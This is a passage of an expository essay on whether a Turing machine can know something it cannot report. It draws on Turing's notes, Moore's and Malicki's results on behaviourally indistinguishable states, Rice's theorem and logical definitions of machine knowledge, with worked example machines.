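# Can a Turing machine know something it cannot report?

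## What a Turing machine's internal state and output are

A Turing machine is an abstract computing device in which a control unit follows a finite table of rules to read and write symbols on an unlimited tape. Alan Turing (1936) introduced it in *On computable numbers, with an application to the Entscheidungsproblem* to make precise what a person can calculate by following fixed rules. (The *Entscheidungsproblem*, or decision problem, is to find a general procedure that tells whether a given formula of logic is provable.) The Turing machine is now the standard mathematical model of an algorithm. Most computer scientists accept the Church–Turing thesis, that a Turing machine can compute anything that any definite procedure can compute, so a theorem about Turing machines is in effect a theorem about programs of every kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* points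 out that the thesis concerns only what a machine computes, not how.

Between its input and its answer, a Turing machine passes through a long series of intermediate conditions and fills its tape with working, and usually very little of this appears in the answer. Whether something left in the working could count as knowledge that the machine cannot report depends on the definition of knowledge, and philosophers and logicians have rival definitions. It depends just as much on what "internal state", "output" and "cannot" mean, because each has several meanings even for a device this simple.

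### The parts of the machine

It helps to take a version of the machine with separate tapes for separate jobs. Katz (2011), in *Notes on Complexity Theory*, gives a standard definition. The machine has a finite set Q of control states, a finite alphabet Γ of symbols, and a transition function δ. With three tapes, the transition function has the form

δ : Q × Γ³ → Q × Γ² × {L, S, R}³.

The machine has an input tape, which it can read but not change, a work tape for notes, and an output tape. Each tape has a head that scans one square at a time. The machine's entire program is a transition function, δ. At each step, δ takes the current control state and the three scanned symbols and determines the next control state, the symbols to write on the work and output tapes, and whether each head moves left, moves right, or stays. The machine begins in a designated start state and applies δ repeatedly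 until it enters a halt state, if it ever does.

Hartmanis and Stearns proved in 1965 that a machine with one tape can compute anything a machine with many tapes can. Extra tapes make it easier to distinguish the machine's working from its answer.

A configuration is the control state, the contents of all the tapes and the positions of the heads at one step. Since δ depends on nothing outside it, the configuration fixes everything the machine does next. (The terms vary. Turing's phrase for this was "complete configuration", and he kept the bare word "configuration" for the control state and the scanned symbol alone. A common modern term is "instantaneous description".)

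Writers use "internal state" to cover different parts of a Turing machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses it for the control state alone. This is too narrow for a question about knowledge, because the control states are finite in number and fixed in advance. A machine with ten of them cannot distinguish eleven cases by control state alone, whatever is on its work tape. The machine's whole configuration is too broad, because it includes the output tape, so everything the machine had already reported would count as internal. The useful sense covers the control state and the work tape.

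Another reason to group the control state with the tape is that a machine's designer can choose how much information to keep in each. Turing modelled his machine on a human clerk, whose state of mind corresponds to the control state. He observed that the clerk could stop after any step, forget everything and resume later, provided he left a written note of how to continue. The note would replace his state of mind. Claude Shannon later proved that every Turing machine can be simulated by one with only two control states. The two-state machine must keep on its tape nearly everything that the original kept in its control state. If knowledge could be held in the control state but not on the tape, a machine would lose knowledge merely because the same information was stored in a different place.

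### Turing's figures and rough notes

Turing's 1936 machines had a single tape, and he used two kinds of symbol to separate the answer from the working. The figures, 0 and 1, form the binary expansion of the number that the machine computes. All other symbols are "rough notes to 'assist the memory'", and only these notes can be erased. He put the figures on every other square, skipping none of these, and kept the squares between them for notes.

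One of his first examples computes the sequence 001011011101111…, in which each run of 1s is one longer than the last. To copy a run and lengthen it, the machine has to keep track of which 1s it has already copied. It prints an x beside the 1s and erases each x when it is no longer needed. The computation depends on these marks, but they are not part of the number.

Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, remark that this arrangement amounts to a write-only output tape. Emil Post, who revised the definition in 1947, disliked the system of alternating squares and dropped it. The usual one-tape machine today has only one kind of symbol, so while it runs, nothing distinguishes the symbols of its answer from those of its intermediate work.

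Turing also meant his machines to run for ever, because the numbers they compute have infinitely many digits. He called a machine "circular" if it prints only finitely many figures. This can happen because the machine gets stuck, or because it "goes on moving, and possibly printing symbols of the second kind", without ever adding another figure. So the founding paper of the subject already describes a machine that keeps working internally for ever after its output has stopped.

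Hamkins and Nenu give an example of how hard it can be to recognise that a machine has printed its last digit. Their machine searches for twin primes, pairs of primes such as 11 and 13 that differ by two, and prints one more digit for each pair it finds. Nobody knows whether there are infinitely many such pairs. If there are not, the machine will at some point print its last digit and go on searching larger and larger numbers, but the output tape will look the same as it would during a long pause between digits.

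Turing cautiously used mental terms to describe the machine's inner workings. He wrote that the machine is, "so to speak", "directly aware" of only the symbol under its head, and that it can, by changing its control state, "effectively remember" some of the symbols it scanned before. Whether this kind of remembering counts as knowing depends on how knowledge is defined.

### What counts as output

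In most textbooks, the output is whatever is on the output tape when the machine halts. If the machine never halts on some input, then, as Katz notes, the function it computes has no value for that input. Under this convention, a machine that writes the correct answer on its output tape after ten steps and then moves its heads back and forth forever has no output, even though the answer can be read from the tape.

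Variants of the halting convention divide internal state from output differently. Lecture slides from Duke University (2013) describe a one-tape version, in which the output is whatever the machine leaves on its only tape. Any notes the machine fails to erase then become part of the answer, or spoil it. For yes-or-no questions, Katz omits the output tape and gives the machine two halt states, one for each answer, so the last control state is the output. Whether a control state is internal therefore depends on whether an observer may read it.

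With a write-only output tape, by contrast, a symbol counts as output as soon as the machine prints it, whether or not the machine ever halts. The machine cannot erase or reread the symbol, so if later steps depend on what it has printed, it must keep a record in its control state or its notes. This convention is the closest to Turing's own, and it suits the question of reporting best because printing happens at a definite time and cannot be undone. A report is then an output that states, in a code fixed beforehand, something that the machine's internal state encodes. If the code could be chosen freely, any output could pass for a report of anything.

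Logicians often need a third arrangement, in which the machine prints an endless list of sentences. Turing described a machine, K, that proves all the provable formulae of first-order logic (the basic logic of "and", "not", "all" and "some") one after another. Every provable formula eventually appears and no unprovable one does, but the fact that a formula hasn't appeared yet never shows that it is unprovable. So "The machine does not assert this sentence" is a claim about an infinite list, and any observer has seen only the beginning of it.

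Turing used K inside a larger machine that computes the digits of a number. To find the next digit, the larger machine runs K and compares each formula that K proves with two candidates, one meaning that the digit is 1 and the other that it is 0. When either appears, the machine prints the digit and starts on the next. It writes a long series of theorems in its notes but outputs only digits. The sentences such a machine derives on its work tape, whether or not it outputs them, form its internal list. This list may contain many sentences that the machine does not print.

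### A machine that counts and prints only "odd" or "even"

In *Computational Complexity*, Arora and Barak (2007) fully specify a three-tape machine that tests whether its input is a palindrome. The machine copies the input onto its work tape, compares the copy backwards with the original, and prints 1 or 0. When it halts, the work tape still holds the entire input, while the output tape holds one bit.

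An even simpler machine on the same pattern counts the 1s in an input string of 0s and 1s. For each 1 it reads, it makes one stroke on the work tape, starting just to the right of a marker at the left end. When the input ends, it moves back over the strokes to find whether their number is odd or even, and prints the result as a single symbol. It needs four control states.

| Control state | Symbol scanned | Action | Next control state |
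|---|---|---|---|
| count | 1 on the input tape | write a stroke on the work tape; move both heads right | count |
| count | 0 on the input tape | move the input head right | count |
| count | blank on the input tape | move the work head left | even so far |
| even so far | stroke on the work tape | move the work head left | odd so far |
| odd so far | stroke on the work tape | move the work head left | even so far |
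| even so far | marker on the work tape | print "even" | halt |
| odd so far | marker on the work tape | print "odd" | halt |

On the input 1011 the machine makes three strokes on its work tape. As it moves back over them, it changes from "even so far" to "odd so far", back to "even so far", and then to "odd so far" again. It then meets the marker, prints "odd" and halts. On the input 0100 it makes one stroke, changes once, prints "odd" and halts. The two runs have the same output and the same final control state, but the first leaves a tally of three on the work tape and the second leaves a tally of one. The runs therefore end in the same internal state if "internal state" means only the control state, but in different internal states if it also includes the notes on the work tape.

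The output leaves out more information about the tally as the input gets longer. A string of four digits can have any of five tallies, and a string of a thousand digits can have any of 1,001, but the output sorts them into only two classes. "Output" covers only what is on the output tape, so the tally is hidden from someone who reads only that. But someone who knew the input's length and counted the machine's steps could work out the tally, because a run takes n + t + 2 steps for an input of length n with tally t. For example, the run on 1011 takes nine steps and the run on 0100 takes seven.

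### Three senses of "cannot report"

The counting machine cannot report its tally, in the sense that its program never prints it. Only two lines of the table print anything, and they print "odd" or "even". This is a weak kind of inability, like that of a clock with no second hand. It results from a designer's choice and doesn't show that tallies are inexpressible.

A different program could do the same internal computation as the counting machine and also print the tally. Only two lines of the table need to change, the ones where the work head passes over a stroke. In each, the new machine also prints a stroke on the output tape. On 1011 it prints three strokes and then "odd", and on 0100 it prints one stroke and then "odd". At every step, it has the same control state and the same marks on its work tape as the old machine.

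The stronger claim also fails in general for anything in a machine's notes. While developing his universal machine (a single machine that can carry out the computation of any other from a description of it), Turing showed how to turn any machine M into a companion machine that outputs the successive complete configurations of M. That output includes everything on M's work tape at each step. The claim becomes plausible again only if we limit the extra work that the printing program may do. A configuration determines what the machine's tape will hold a trillion steps later, but a program that prints those contents may have to carry out the trillion steps first.

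In a third sense, a machine cannot report something if it cannot print it truthfully. Consider the sentence "The output tape of this machine is blank." The sentence is true of the counting machine until its last step, and the internal state carries this information, since each control state other than "halt" occurs only while the output tape is blank. But printing the sentence would make it false. Revising the machine's table would not help, because the sentence is about the tape it would be printed on. A second machine with its own output tape can print the same fact about the first. Similarly, a Gödel sentence is an arithmetical sentence that is true exactly if it is missing from a given list, so the machine that prints the list cannot print the sentence truthfully.

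These senses support very different conclusions. If a program happens never to print something, we learn little about whether it could have. If one machine would make a sentence false by printing it, another machine may still be able to print that sentence without making it false. An argument that moves from "the machine cannot say it" to a limit on machines in general has to show that it uses "cannot say" in the same sense throughout.

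### The halting problem and the recursion theorem

There is no general method for checking even the weakest of these claims, that a given program never prints a given thing. This follows from the undecidability of the halting problem, the theorem that no algorithm decides, for every program and input, whether the program halts on that input.

Hamkins and Nenu present the usual proof, which is by contradiction. If such an algorithm existed, we could use it to build a program q that takes the text of a program p as input and determines whether p would halt when given its own text. Program q would then loop forever if p would halt, and halt if p would not. Given its own text, q would therefore halt if and only if it did not halt. This is a contradiction, so the algorithm does not exist.

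Textbooks commonly credit this result to Turing, but the word "halt" does not occur in his paper. Hamkins and Nenu trace the argument to a 1952 book by the logician Stephen Kleene and the name "halting problem" to a 1958 book by Martin Davis. Turing proved that no machine can determine, from the description of an arbitrary machine, whether that machine will ever print a given symbol, a result closer to the question of reporting. The two problems are nearly the same. One can alter any program so that it prints a special symbol just before it halts and at no other time, so a procedure that predicted the printing would also predict the halting. Conversely, one can make a program halt when, and only when, it prints the given symbol.

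If a program prints the symbol, running it long enough will show that, but no amount of waiting can establish that a program never prints it, and no general procedure can replace the waiting. We can still settle the question for particular programs. For example, the counting machine's seven-line table is enough to show that it never prints its tally. Katz adds that industry checks programs for termination all the time, with tools that sometimes wrongly claim that a program will not halt. The theorem allows such tools because it rules out only a procedure that is right about every program.

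The other theorem, Kleene's recursion theorem, shows that a program can obtain its own complete description, even though it seems that no program could contain one, since the description would have to include a description of itself, and so on without end. Kleene first proved the theorem in the 1930s. In the version given in MIT OpenCourseWare's *18.404/6.840 Lecture 11* (2020), for any machine T there is a machine R that, on every input w, does what T would do if it received both w and the description of R.

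R consists of three parts that run in turn, A, B and T. A writes the description of B and T on the tape. B then works out the description of A from that text. B needs no copy of A to do this, because A is simply the program that prints the text, and a mechanical procedure turns any text into the program that prints it. B joins the two descriptions into a description of the whole of R and passes this to T along with w. The same method works in English. If the instruction "Write the following twice, the second time in quotes" is followed by those same words in quotation marks, anyone who obeys it will write out the complete instruction again.

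"Obtain your own description" is therefore a legitimate step in any program. The machine obtains its table of rules, not the current contents of its tapes. From the table and the input, it can still reconstruct any earlier configuration by simulating its own run from the start. The lecture also uses the theorem to give a quicker proof of undecidability. Suppose some procedure could always determine whether a given machine will accept a given input, that is, halt with the answer yes. A machine could then obtain its own description, apply the procedure to itself, and do the opposite of what the procedure predicts. This is a contradiction, so no such procedure exists. Even a machine with its complete program on its tape therefore has no general method for predicting what programs, including its own, will do.

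## Internal differences that behaviour does not reveal

The machine that counts 1s and prints only "odd" or "even" can end two runs with the same output but different tallies in its notes. An observer could look for such a difference by giving the machine further inputs and watching how it responds. Edward Moore worked out the limits of this method in *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956). (A *Gedankenexperiment* is a thought experiment.) Moore's machines are simpler than Turing's because they have no tape for notes. Each has a finite number of states, takes one input symbol at a time, and shows an output symbol that depends only on its present state. The observer has the machine's full table but doesn't know its present state. He chooses the inputs and records the outputs.

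Moore calls two states distinguishable if some sequence of inputs leads to different outputs depending on which state the machine started in. If no sequence does, the states are indistinguishable, and no experiment can detect the difference between them.

A simple example is a box with a button, a lamp and a hidden dial with four positions, A, B, C and D. Each press moves the dial to the next position, and from D it returns to A. The lamp is on at B and D and off at A and C. The dial therefore tracks the number of presses up to multiples of four, while the lamp shows only whether that number is odd or even. A box at A and a box at C look the same now, and they will continue to look the same as long as both are pressed the same number of times. The same is true of B and D. Someone who had watched the box from the beginning could tell A from C, but only by counting the presses.

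A state affects the output only through the symbol it shows now and the states it leads to. If two states show the same symbol now and after every sequence of inputs, the difference between them never affects the output. This is easy to check in a finite machine, because Moore's results imply that if any sequence of inputs distinguishes two states of a machine with n states, some sequence of fewer than n inputs does. For the box, three presses are enough to establish that A and C are duplicates.

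A difference can also escape the observer because the experiment destroys it. Moore gives an example with four states and two inputs.

| State | Output | Next state on input 0 | Next state on input 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Any two of these states are distinguishable, but if the machine starts in state 1, an observer with only one copy can't establish this. If he begins with input 0, he can't rule out state 3, because states 1 and 3 both lead to state 4 and the runs are identical from then on. If he begins with input 1, he can't rule out state 2, because states 1 and 2 both lead to state 3. Moore compared this to the uncertainty principle in physics. An observer with two copies of the machine in the same state could identify that state by trying a different first input on each.

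All this assumes that the observer has the machine's table. An observer who knows nothing about the machine cannot identify it by any finite experiment, because some other machine would give the same outputs during the experiment and different ones later. A box with a million-position dial might behave exactly like the four-position box until the last position, where the lamp fails to light.

### Malicki's theorem

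Moore also showed how to remove duplicate states. If a machine can get from any of its states to any other, there is a unique smallest machine that no experiment can tell from it, and any two of the smallest machine's states can be told apart by some experiment. For the box, the smallest machine has a dial with two positions.

Malicki (2021), in *A Formal Analysis of the Concept of Behavioral Individuation of Mental States*, independently proves a theorem similar to Moore's for Turing machines. His subject is functionalism, which he describes as the view that the mind is essentially a computational device. In an early version of this view, Hilary Putnam proposed that a mental state such as pain is a control state of a Turing machine, together with certain conditions of the tape and head. This seemed to offer a way to describe mental states without reducing them to behaviour. Malicki examines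 whether the Turing machine model by itself provides one.

Malicki's machines have one tape and never halt, because their tables give an instruction for every control state and symbol. He starts a machine in a control state q, with any marks on the tape and the head at any square, and records the tape's contents and the head's position at every step, but not the control state. The set of all such records is the "behavioral disposition" of q. Two control states are behaviourally equivalent if they have the same disposition, and two machines are behaviourally equivalent if their start states are. A control state is "behaviorally individuated" if no other control state of the same machine is equivalent to it. Malicki proves that every Turing machine is behaviourally equivalent to one in which every control state is behaviourally individuated.

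His proof turns the first machine into the second by a series of small changes. The proof is easiest to follow on a machine with the same structure as the box. This machine starts in A, moves its head right at every step, and erases every second stroke it meets.

| Control state | On a stroke | On a blank |
|---|---|---|
| A | leave the stroke; go to B | stay in A |
| B | erase the stroke; go to C | stay in B |
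| C | leave the stroke; go to D | stay in C |
| D | erase the stroke; go to A | stay in D |

If the machine starts at the left of four strokes in a row, it erases only the second and fourth. A and C are equivalent, and so are B and D.

We remove C by redirecting to A the two instructions that lead to C, one in B's row (for a stroke) and one in C's own row (for a blank). Malicki redirects them one at a time. Once nothing leads to C, we delete it and its row of the table. The only instruction that still leads to D is the one in D's own row, for a blank. We redirect it to B, which is equivalent to D, and delete D. The remaining machine has two control states. A leaves a stroke and goes to B, and B erases a stroke and goes to A. An observer can tell the two states apart by putting a stroke under the head.

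Malicki has to show that redirecting an instruction never changes the machine's behaviour, even though a run may use that instruction any number of times. He imagines a hybrid machine that follows the new table for the first n uses of the instruction and the old table after that. The hybrids for n and n + 1 do the same thing until the (n + 1)th use, when one goes to C and the other to A. From there both follow the old table, in which A and C are equivalent, so their behaviour remains the same. All the hybrids therefore behave like the original machine, which is the hybrid for n = 0. If the fully altered machine ever behaved differently, the difference would appear after finitely many steps, and so after finitely many uses of the instruction. One of the hybrids would then show the same difference, but none does.

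The procedure must also end. Without a further rule, we could redirect an instruction from C to A, then back to C, forever. Malicki therefore ranks the control states, with the start state at the top, and always redirects instructions from the lower-ranked of two equivalent states to the higher. The procedure ends because a table has finitely many instructions, and each can move up the ranking only finitely many times. The start state is never the lower of a pair, so the procedure never deletes it.

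### What the theorem does not reach

Malicki concludes that within machine functionalism alone, "mental states can be reduced to behavioral states". This depends on a broad definition of behaviour. He treats the tape as the machine's environment, so anything the machine writes on it is observable. He says his conclusions would still hold if the head's position were treated as internal, but the tape's contents are observable in either case. The theorem therefore covers only control states. It doesn't apply to what a machine writes on a private work tape, where the counting machine keeps its tally.

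The definition causes trouble when Malicki extends his result to representational theories of mind, in which the tape stores the mind's own representations. In his example, Jones expects to meet Cecil at the railway station if his control unit is in the state "I expect to …" and the relevant part of the tape encodes "meet Cecil at the railway station". To tell Jones's control states apart by their "behaviour", an observer would have to read the representations in Jones's mind. Malicki accepts that "representational dispositions" would be a better name. But then the theorem explains one part of the mind in terms of another, without reference to outward behaviour.

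To model private notes, we need to let the observer see less. Goldin (2000), in *Persistent Turing Machines as a Model of Interactive Computation*, describes machines that receive a stream of inputs and produce an output for each. According to *Turing machines, transition systems, and interaction*, each exchange is an ordinary Turing machine computation, and a work tape keeps its contents from one exchange to the next. Goldin defines a machine's behaviour by its streams of inputs and outputs, so the observer doesn't see the work tape.

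The counterpart of Malicki's theorem is false for these machines. A counterexample is a persistent machine that takes the text of a program p as its first input, stores it on its work tape and prints "ready". At every later input it runs p for one more step, then prints 1 if p has halted and 0 if it has not. If p never halts, the machine prints 0 forever. So all programs that never halt leave the machine in behaviourally equivalent internal states, although the contents of its work tape differ for each program.

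Suppose another machine behaved in the same way but had no two equivalent internal states. Every program that never halts would leave this machine in the same internal state, and every program that halts would leave it in some other state. We could then find out whether a program halts by entering its text, waiting for "ready" and inspecting the work tape. Since no algorithm solves the halting problem, no such machine exists. We can always remove duplicate control states in principle, but a machine with private notes may be unable to do its job without internal differences that no observer could detect.

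Even for control states, the theorem doesn't reveal the hidden difference, but replaces the machine with another that lacks it. The four-state eraser is in different control states after two strokes and after four, while the control states of its two-state replacement distinguish only odd from even. Malicki grants that the original machine may be the right model of a given mind, but argues that behaviour can't establish this and that we would need further arguments. He doubts that examining the physical mechanism would supply them, because any deterministic model of the mind with finitely many parts can be regarded as a realization of a Turing machine, and he finds no convincing formal account of a machine's internal structure. The doubt is reasonable for brains, since nobody has a table matching physical conditions to control states. It is much less reasonable for a device built from a known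 design, such as the box with the lamp, which anyone can open to see whether the dial has four positions or two.

A machine does not report a control state simply because an observer can identify it. A doctor who taps a patient's knee may learn from the reflex that a nerve is damaged, but the patient has not told him so. Similarly, an observer can tell which state the two-state eraser is in by whether it erases a stroke or leaves it alone, but the observer has to choose the test and use the machine's table to interpret the result. A report would have to state which control state the machine was in, and the eraser prints no such statement. So a machine may report none of its control states, even if they can all be distinguished by its behaviour.

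### Why no general method finds the hidden differences

We can find the duplicate states in Moore's finite machines by trying every input sequence up to a known length. Malicki's proof requires picking out pairs of equivalent control states but gives no method for finding them, and no method works for every Turing machine.

No general method can decide whether two control states are behaviourally equivalent, because such a method would also solve the halting problem. Given any program P that needs no input, we can build a machine that contains two copies of it, one starting in control state S and the other in control state S′. Both copies make the same marks and head movements while running P, but if P finishes, the first prints 1 and the second prints 0. To stop marks already on the tape from interfering with P, each copy puts up two end markers and works between them, and whenever it moves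 a marker outwards to gain a square, it erases whatever was there. S and S′ are therefore behaviourally equivalent exactly when P never halts.

The whole tape is in view throughout this argument, so the difficulty comes from how long a difference between two states can take to appear, not from anything being private. An observer who tries more and more tapes for more and more steps will eventually see any difference that exists, but if there is none, he will go on for ever without learning that. Moore's limit on the length of an experiment can have no computable counterpart here, because the observer could use it to know when to stop, which would settle the question. So although Malicki's procedure always leads to a machine of the kind he describes, no program can carry it out for every machine.

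Suppose a machine has a number n stored as a note on its work tape and, when prompted, prints "yes" if there is an odd perfect number below n and "no" otherwise. (A perfect number, such as 6 or 28, is the sum of its smaller divisors.) Mathematicians have searched for an odd perfect number for centuries and haven't found one. If none exists, the machine prints "no" whatever n is, so the note never affects the output, even though the machine reads it every time.

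*Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (Rice, 1953) proves a theorem showing that the difficulty in such cases goes beyond hard arithmetic. Rice considers programs that take a number and may return a number, and associates each with the set of all values it returns. He proves that if some of these sets have a property and others lack it, no general method can determine from a program whether its set has that property.

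The number that the program takes can represent the machine's stored note. If the program always gives an answer, the note can affect the output exactly when the set of answers has at least two members. Some sets have at least two members and others don't, so by Rice's theorem no general method can determine whether the contents of a note affect what a machine prints.

The program must always give an answer, because otherwise it might print 0 for some notes and run for ever on others. Its set of answers would then have only one member, even though the note made a difference. Rice covers this condition by proving his theorem again for programs that return a value for every number. He then extends it to programs for primitive recursive functions, which need only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before the loop begins. These programs always halt, but there is still no general way to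 tell whether their notes affect their answers.

There is also no general test for whether a particular word stored on a machine's work tape influences its output. A machine can store a word, run some program P without changing the word, and print it if P halts. The word influences the output only if P halts, so such a test would solve the halting problem.

Rice adds that special methods will exist for particular programs. His theorem also concerns only what a program computes, not how it is written. We can find out whether a machine has four control states, for example, by counting the rows of its table. Sakharov's summary in the online encyclopaedia MathWorld, that only trivial properties of programs are algorithmically decidable, is therefore too broad if taken literally. We can often tell from a machine's table or tape whether it has a hidden state or a stored note, but we can't determine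 in general whether that state or note will ever matter to an observer.

### Adding a copying routine

These results apply to machines whose tables are fixed. If we can change the table, accessing a machine's notes may take very little work. Changing two lines made the counting machine print its tally while it checked the strokes, but a separate routine can also print the tally at the end. The counting machine finishes with its work head on the marker at the left end of its strokes. Instead of halting there, it can enter a new control state, "copy", which prints the strokes one by one.

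| Control state | Symbol scanned on the work tape | Action | Next control state |
|---|---|---|---|
| even so far | marker | print "even"; move the work and output heads right | copy |
| odd so far | marker | print "odd"; move the work and output heads right | copy |
| copy | stroke | print a stroke; move the work and output heads right | copy |
| copy | blank | none | halt |

The extended machine takes thirteen steps on the input 1011, while the original takes nine. The routine runs after the count is complete, so it does not affect how the machine counts.

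The original machine therefore fails to report its tally only because its table has no routine for copying it out. The table also determines how much a reader can learn from a copied note. Anyone can read strokes, but a similar routine added to a machine with an obscure notation would print marks that the reader could not interpret without a key.

A change of this kind can also distinguish two devices that no experiment could tell apart. Suppose we add a second lamp to each box, to be wired to position C of the dial. In the four-position box, the new lamp lights up once every four presses. The two-position box has no position C. Replacing its dial with a larger one would add a count that the box did not have before, whereas the new lamp on the four-position box only displays a count that was already there. Before the change, neither box shows whether the number of presses is a multiple of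 four, although the four-position box contains the answer.

Copying the notes does not produce everything that follows from them. The persistent machine described above stores the text of a program p, and a short routine could make it print that text. The text also determines whether p will ever halt, but no routine, however long, could make the machine correctly print whether p halts for every program p it might store.

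## What it takes for a machine to know something

The counting machine's work tape holds a tally, and the dial of the four-position box keeps a partial record of how often someone has pressed its button, but it is less clear whether either device knows anything. Computer scientists have defined machine knowledge in several ways for different purposes, and Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, doubt that any one definition is uniquely correct. Under one narrow definition they mention, a processor knows a fact only if it is written explicitly in the part of its storage that serves as its database. By that standard, the counting machine would know its tally only if we agreed to read a row of strokes as a sentence.

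Three broader tests are more useful here: what a machine's internal state guarantees about the world, what an outside procedure could obtain from the machine, and what information can guide the machine's actions. These tests give the same result for some machines but not for others.

### Knowledge by internal state

Halpern and Moses wanted to make sense of how engineers talk about networks. An engineer will say that once a computer receives an acknowledgement, it "knows" that its message has arrived and can safely discard its copy. Their definition starts from the set of all possible runs of a system. At each moment in a run, a processor has a "view", which may include all or only part of what has happened to it. The processor knows a fact if the fact holds whenever the processor has that same view, in any possible run. *Reasoning about Knowledge* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1995) made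 this approach standard.

We can apply the definition to the counting machine by taking its internal state as its view and assuming that it receives only the 16 possible inputs of four binary digits. If the machine halts with three strokes on its work tape, the input was 0111, 1011, 1101 or 1110. All four contain more 1s than 0s, so the machine knows that its input did. It doesn't know that the first digit was 1, because one of the four begins with 0. For someone who sees only the output "odd", eight inputs are possible, the four with three 1s and the four with a single 1, so that person doesn't know whether there were more 1s than 0s. In this sense, the machine knows something that it has not reported.

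What the machine knows depends on what we include in the view. The input is still on the input tape when the machine halts, so if the view included that tape, the machine would know every digit. What it knows also depends on which runs are possible. If the machine could receive inputs of any length, three strokes would be compatible with both 111 and 1110000, and the machine would no longer know that the 1s were in the majority, even though its internal state would be the same. So to tell what a machine knows in this sense, we need to inspect the machine and also know what could have put it in that state.

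The four-position box passes the test too. If every run starts at A, a box at C knows that the number of presses is not a multiple of four, even though no experiment on the box can distinguish C from A. If the dial could have started at any position, the box knows nothing about the number of presses.

A whole machine can also know something, in this sense, that none of its parts knows. Suppose one processor counts the 1s in a binary input of any length, a second counts all the digits, and they exchange no messages. Neither knows the number of 0s, but subtracting the first count from the second gives it. Halpern and Moses call this "distributed knowledge" and define it as what a single agent would know if it had the views of every member of the group. If only the first processor can write to the output tape, the machine as a whole knows the number of 0s but cannot print it without a new connection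 between its parts.

### Logical omniscience

Suppose a machine has the number 8633 on its work tape and has never done anything with it. Whenever 8633 is on the tape, the number on the tape is 89 × 97, because arithmetic is the same in every possible situation. So by the internal-state test, the machine knows the factors of its number without having computed them. If the tape instead held a 600-digit number that nobody can factor, the machine would know those factors too.

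A machine could at least factor a number given enough time. But the same test implies that the persistent machine, which stores the text of a program, knows whether that program will ever halt, although no algorithm can answer this for every program.

On the possible-situations definition, an agent knows every logical truth and everything that follows from what it knows. Logicians call this the problem of logical omniscience. *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge* therefore restricts the definition to "ideal knowers". The definition is still useful to an engineer who wants to prove that no computer on a network could have detected a fault, because the proof depends on what information each computer has, however hard that information would be to use. But the definition credits the machine with reasoning that the engineer does, or that nobody does.

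Goldreich and Petrank (1997), in *Quantifying Knowledge Complexity*, treat knowledge as a gain in what one can compute, and use two examples to distinguish it from information. Bob can do only computations of feasible length, while Alice has no such limit. In the first example, Alice sends Bob a long random string. By the usual measure he receives a great deal of information, but he could have made such a string himself by tossing coins, so Goldreich and Petrank count it as no knowledge. In the second, Alice sends Bob the prime factors of a large number he already has. He receives no information, because the number determines its factors, but he gains knowledge because he can now carry out computations that were beyond him before.

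The first example needs a qualification, since a random string would be useful if Alice had also used it as her password. The second example is enough to show the problem with the 8633 machine. Its tape contains all the information about the factors, but not the result of computing them.

### Algorithmic knowledge

Halpern, Moses and Vardi, in *Algorithmic Knowledge* (1994), respond to the problem by adding the machine's methods to the model. They divide an agent's local state into data and an algorithm. Given a sentence and the data, the algorithm returns "Yes" if it finds that the agent knows the sentence, "No" if it finds that it doesn't, and "?" if it can't tell. The agent has algorithmic knowledge of the sentence if the answer is "Yes". The answer can remain on a work tape, so algorithmic knowledge doesn't require a report either.

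The algorithm as described so far can return "Yes" to a falsehood, in which case the agent has only a belief. Halpern and colleagues call an algorithm sound if its "Yes" and "No" answers always agree with what the agent knows by the internal-state test. Soundness is easy to achieve, because an algorithm that always returns "?" never gives a wrong answer. Halpern and colleagues connect expertise with how rarely the algorithm returns "?". An expert and a novice at blackjack may see the same cards and so have the same data, but the expert has a better algorithm.

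The algorithm has to be part of the agent's state because otherwise every agent would have an algorithm for every question. For example, one algorithm always answers "Yes" and another always answers "No", so one of them correctly answers whether a particular program p halts. The persistent machine could execute either, but that doesn't help unless it can also choose between them.

Now suppose the 8633 machine has a routine that divides its number by 2, 3, 4 and so on until a division leaves no remainder. It reaches 89 on the eighty-eighth division, and the quotient is 97. The machine needs this routine, or some other method, to find the factors. The same routine would eventually factor a 600-digit number, but could take far longer than the age of the universe, so we also need a time limit. Scott Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) takes this approach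 to ordinary cases. It explains knowing the rules of bridge, for example, as having an internal method for answering a large range of questions in a reasonable time.

Someone who can efficiently compute two functions can presumably compute their sum. Aaronson also considers whether combining principles like this one would bring back omniscience, by implying that the person can efficiently compute everything. It would not, given what computer scientists usually mean by "efficient", which is that a computation runs in polynomial time: the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Adding two polynomial-time functions, or applying one to the result of the other, always produces another polynomial-time function, and some computable functions can never be reached this way.

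A yes-or-no question can contain the answer it is meant to test for. A machine that can multiply will correctly return "Yes" to "My number is 89 × 97" after one multiplication. It could do the same for the 600-digit number if someone put the right factors in the question. This shows that the machine can recognise the factors, which is much less than being able to find them. To exclude such cases, we have to use questions that don't contain the answer, such as "Does my number have a factor between 2 and 50?" A machine that could answer all questions of this form could find a factor by repeatedly halving the range.

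Algorithmic knowledge also grows as a machine works. Halpern and colleagues describe an agent that adds newly deduced sentences to a store at each step and knows only those it has deduced so far. In *Deductive Algorithmic Knowledge*, too, an agent's explicit knowledge comes from applying rules of deduction. For a machine that prints only some of the sentences it derives, the store is its internal list up to the present step. (Logicians who study what a machine can know about itself often count instead every sentence that it would ever enumerate.)

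The counting machine has no general routine for answering questions, but the last two lines of its table test whether the tally is odd. So on the input 1011 the machine has algorithmic knowledge that its tally is odd, but not that its tally is three. To know that the tally is three, it would need a routine that compared the strokes with a number.

### Knowledge by extraction

Cryptographers began studying what it means for a machine to know something because they needed a way for one party to prove that it knows a secret. Suppose a computer claims to know the prime factors of a large number. Its proof has to show that it knows the factors. Proving that they exist isn't enough, because every whole number above 1 has a prime factorization.

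Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff suggested a definition in passing in the 1980s, and Feige, Fiat and Shamir developed it in *Zero Knowledge Proofs of Identity* (1987). A machine A knows a string S if some efficient machine with complete control over A can print S by interacting with it. The second machine is now called an "extractor". Feige and colleagues point out that this definition is broad enough that A need not be "aware" of S. The string may be in a part of A's program that A never reads, appear only briefly on its work tape, or emerge only when the extractor combines the results of many runs.

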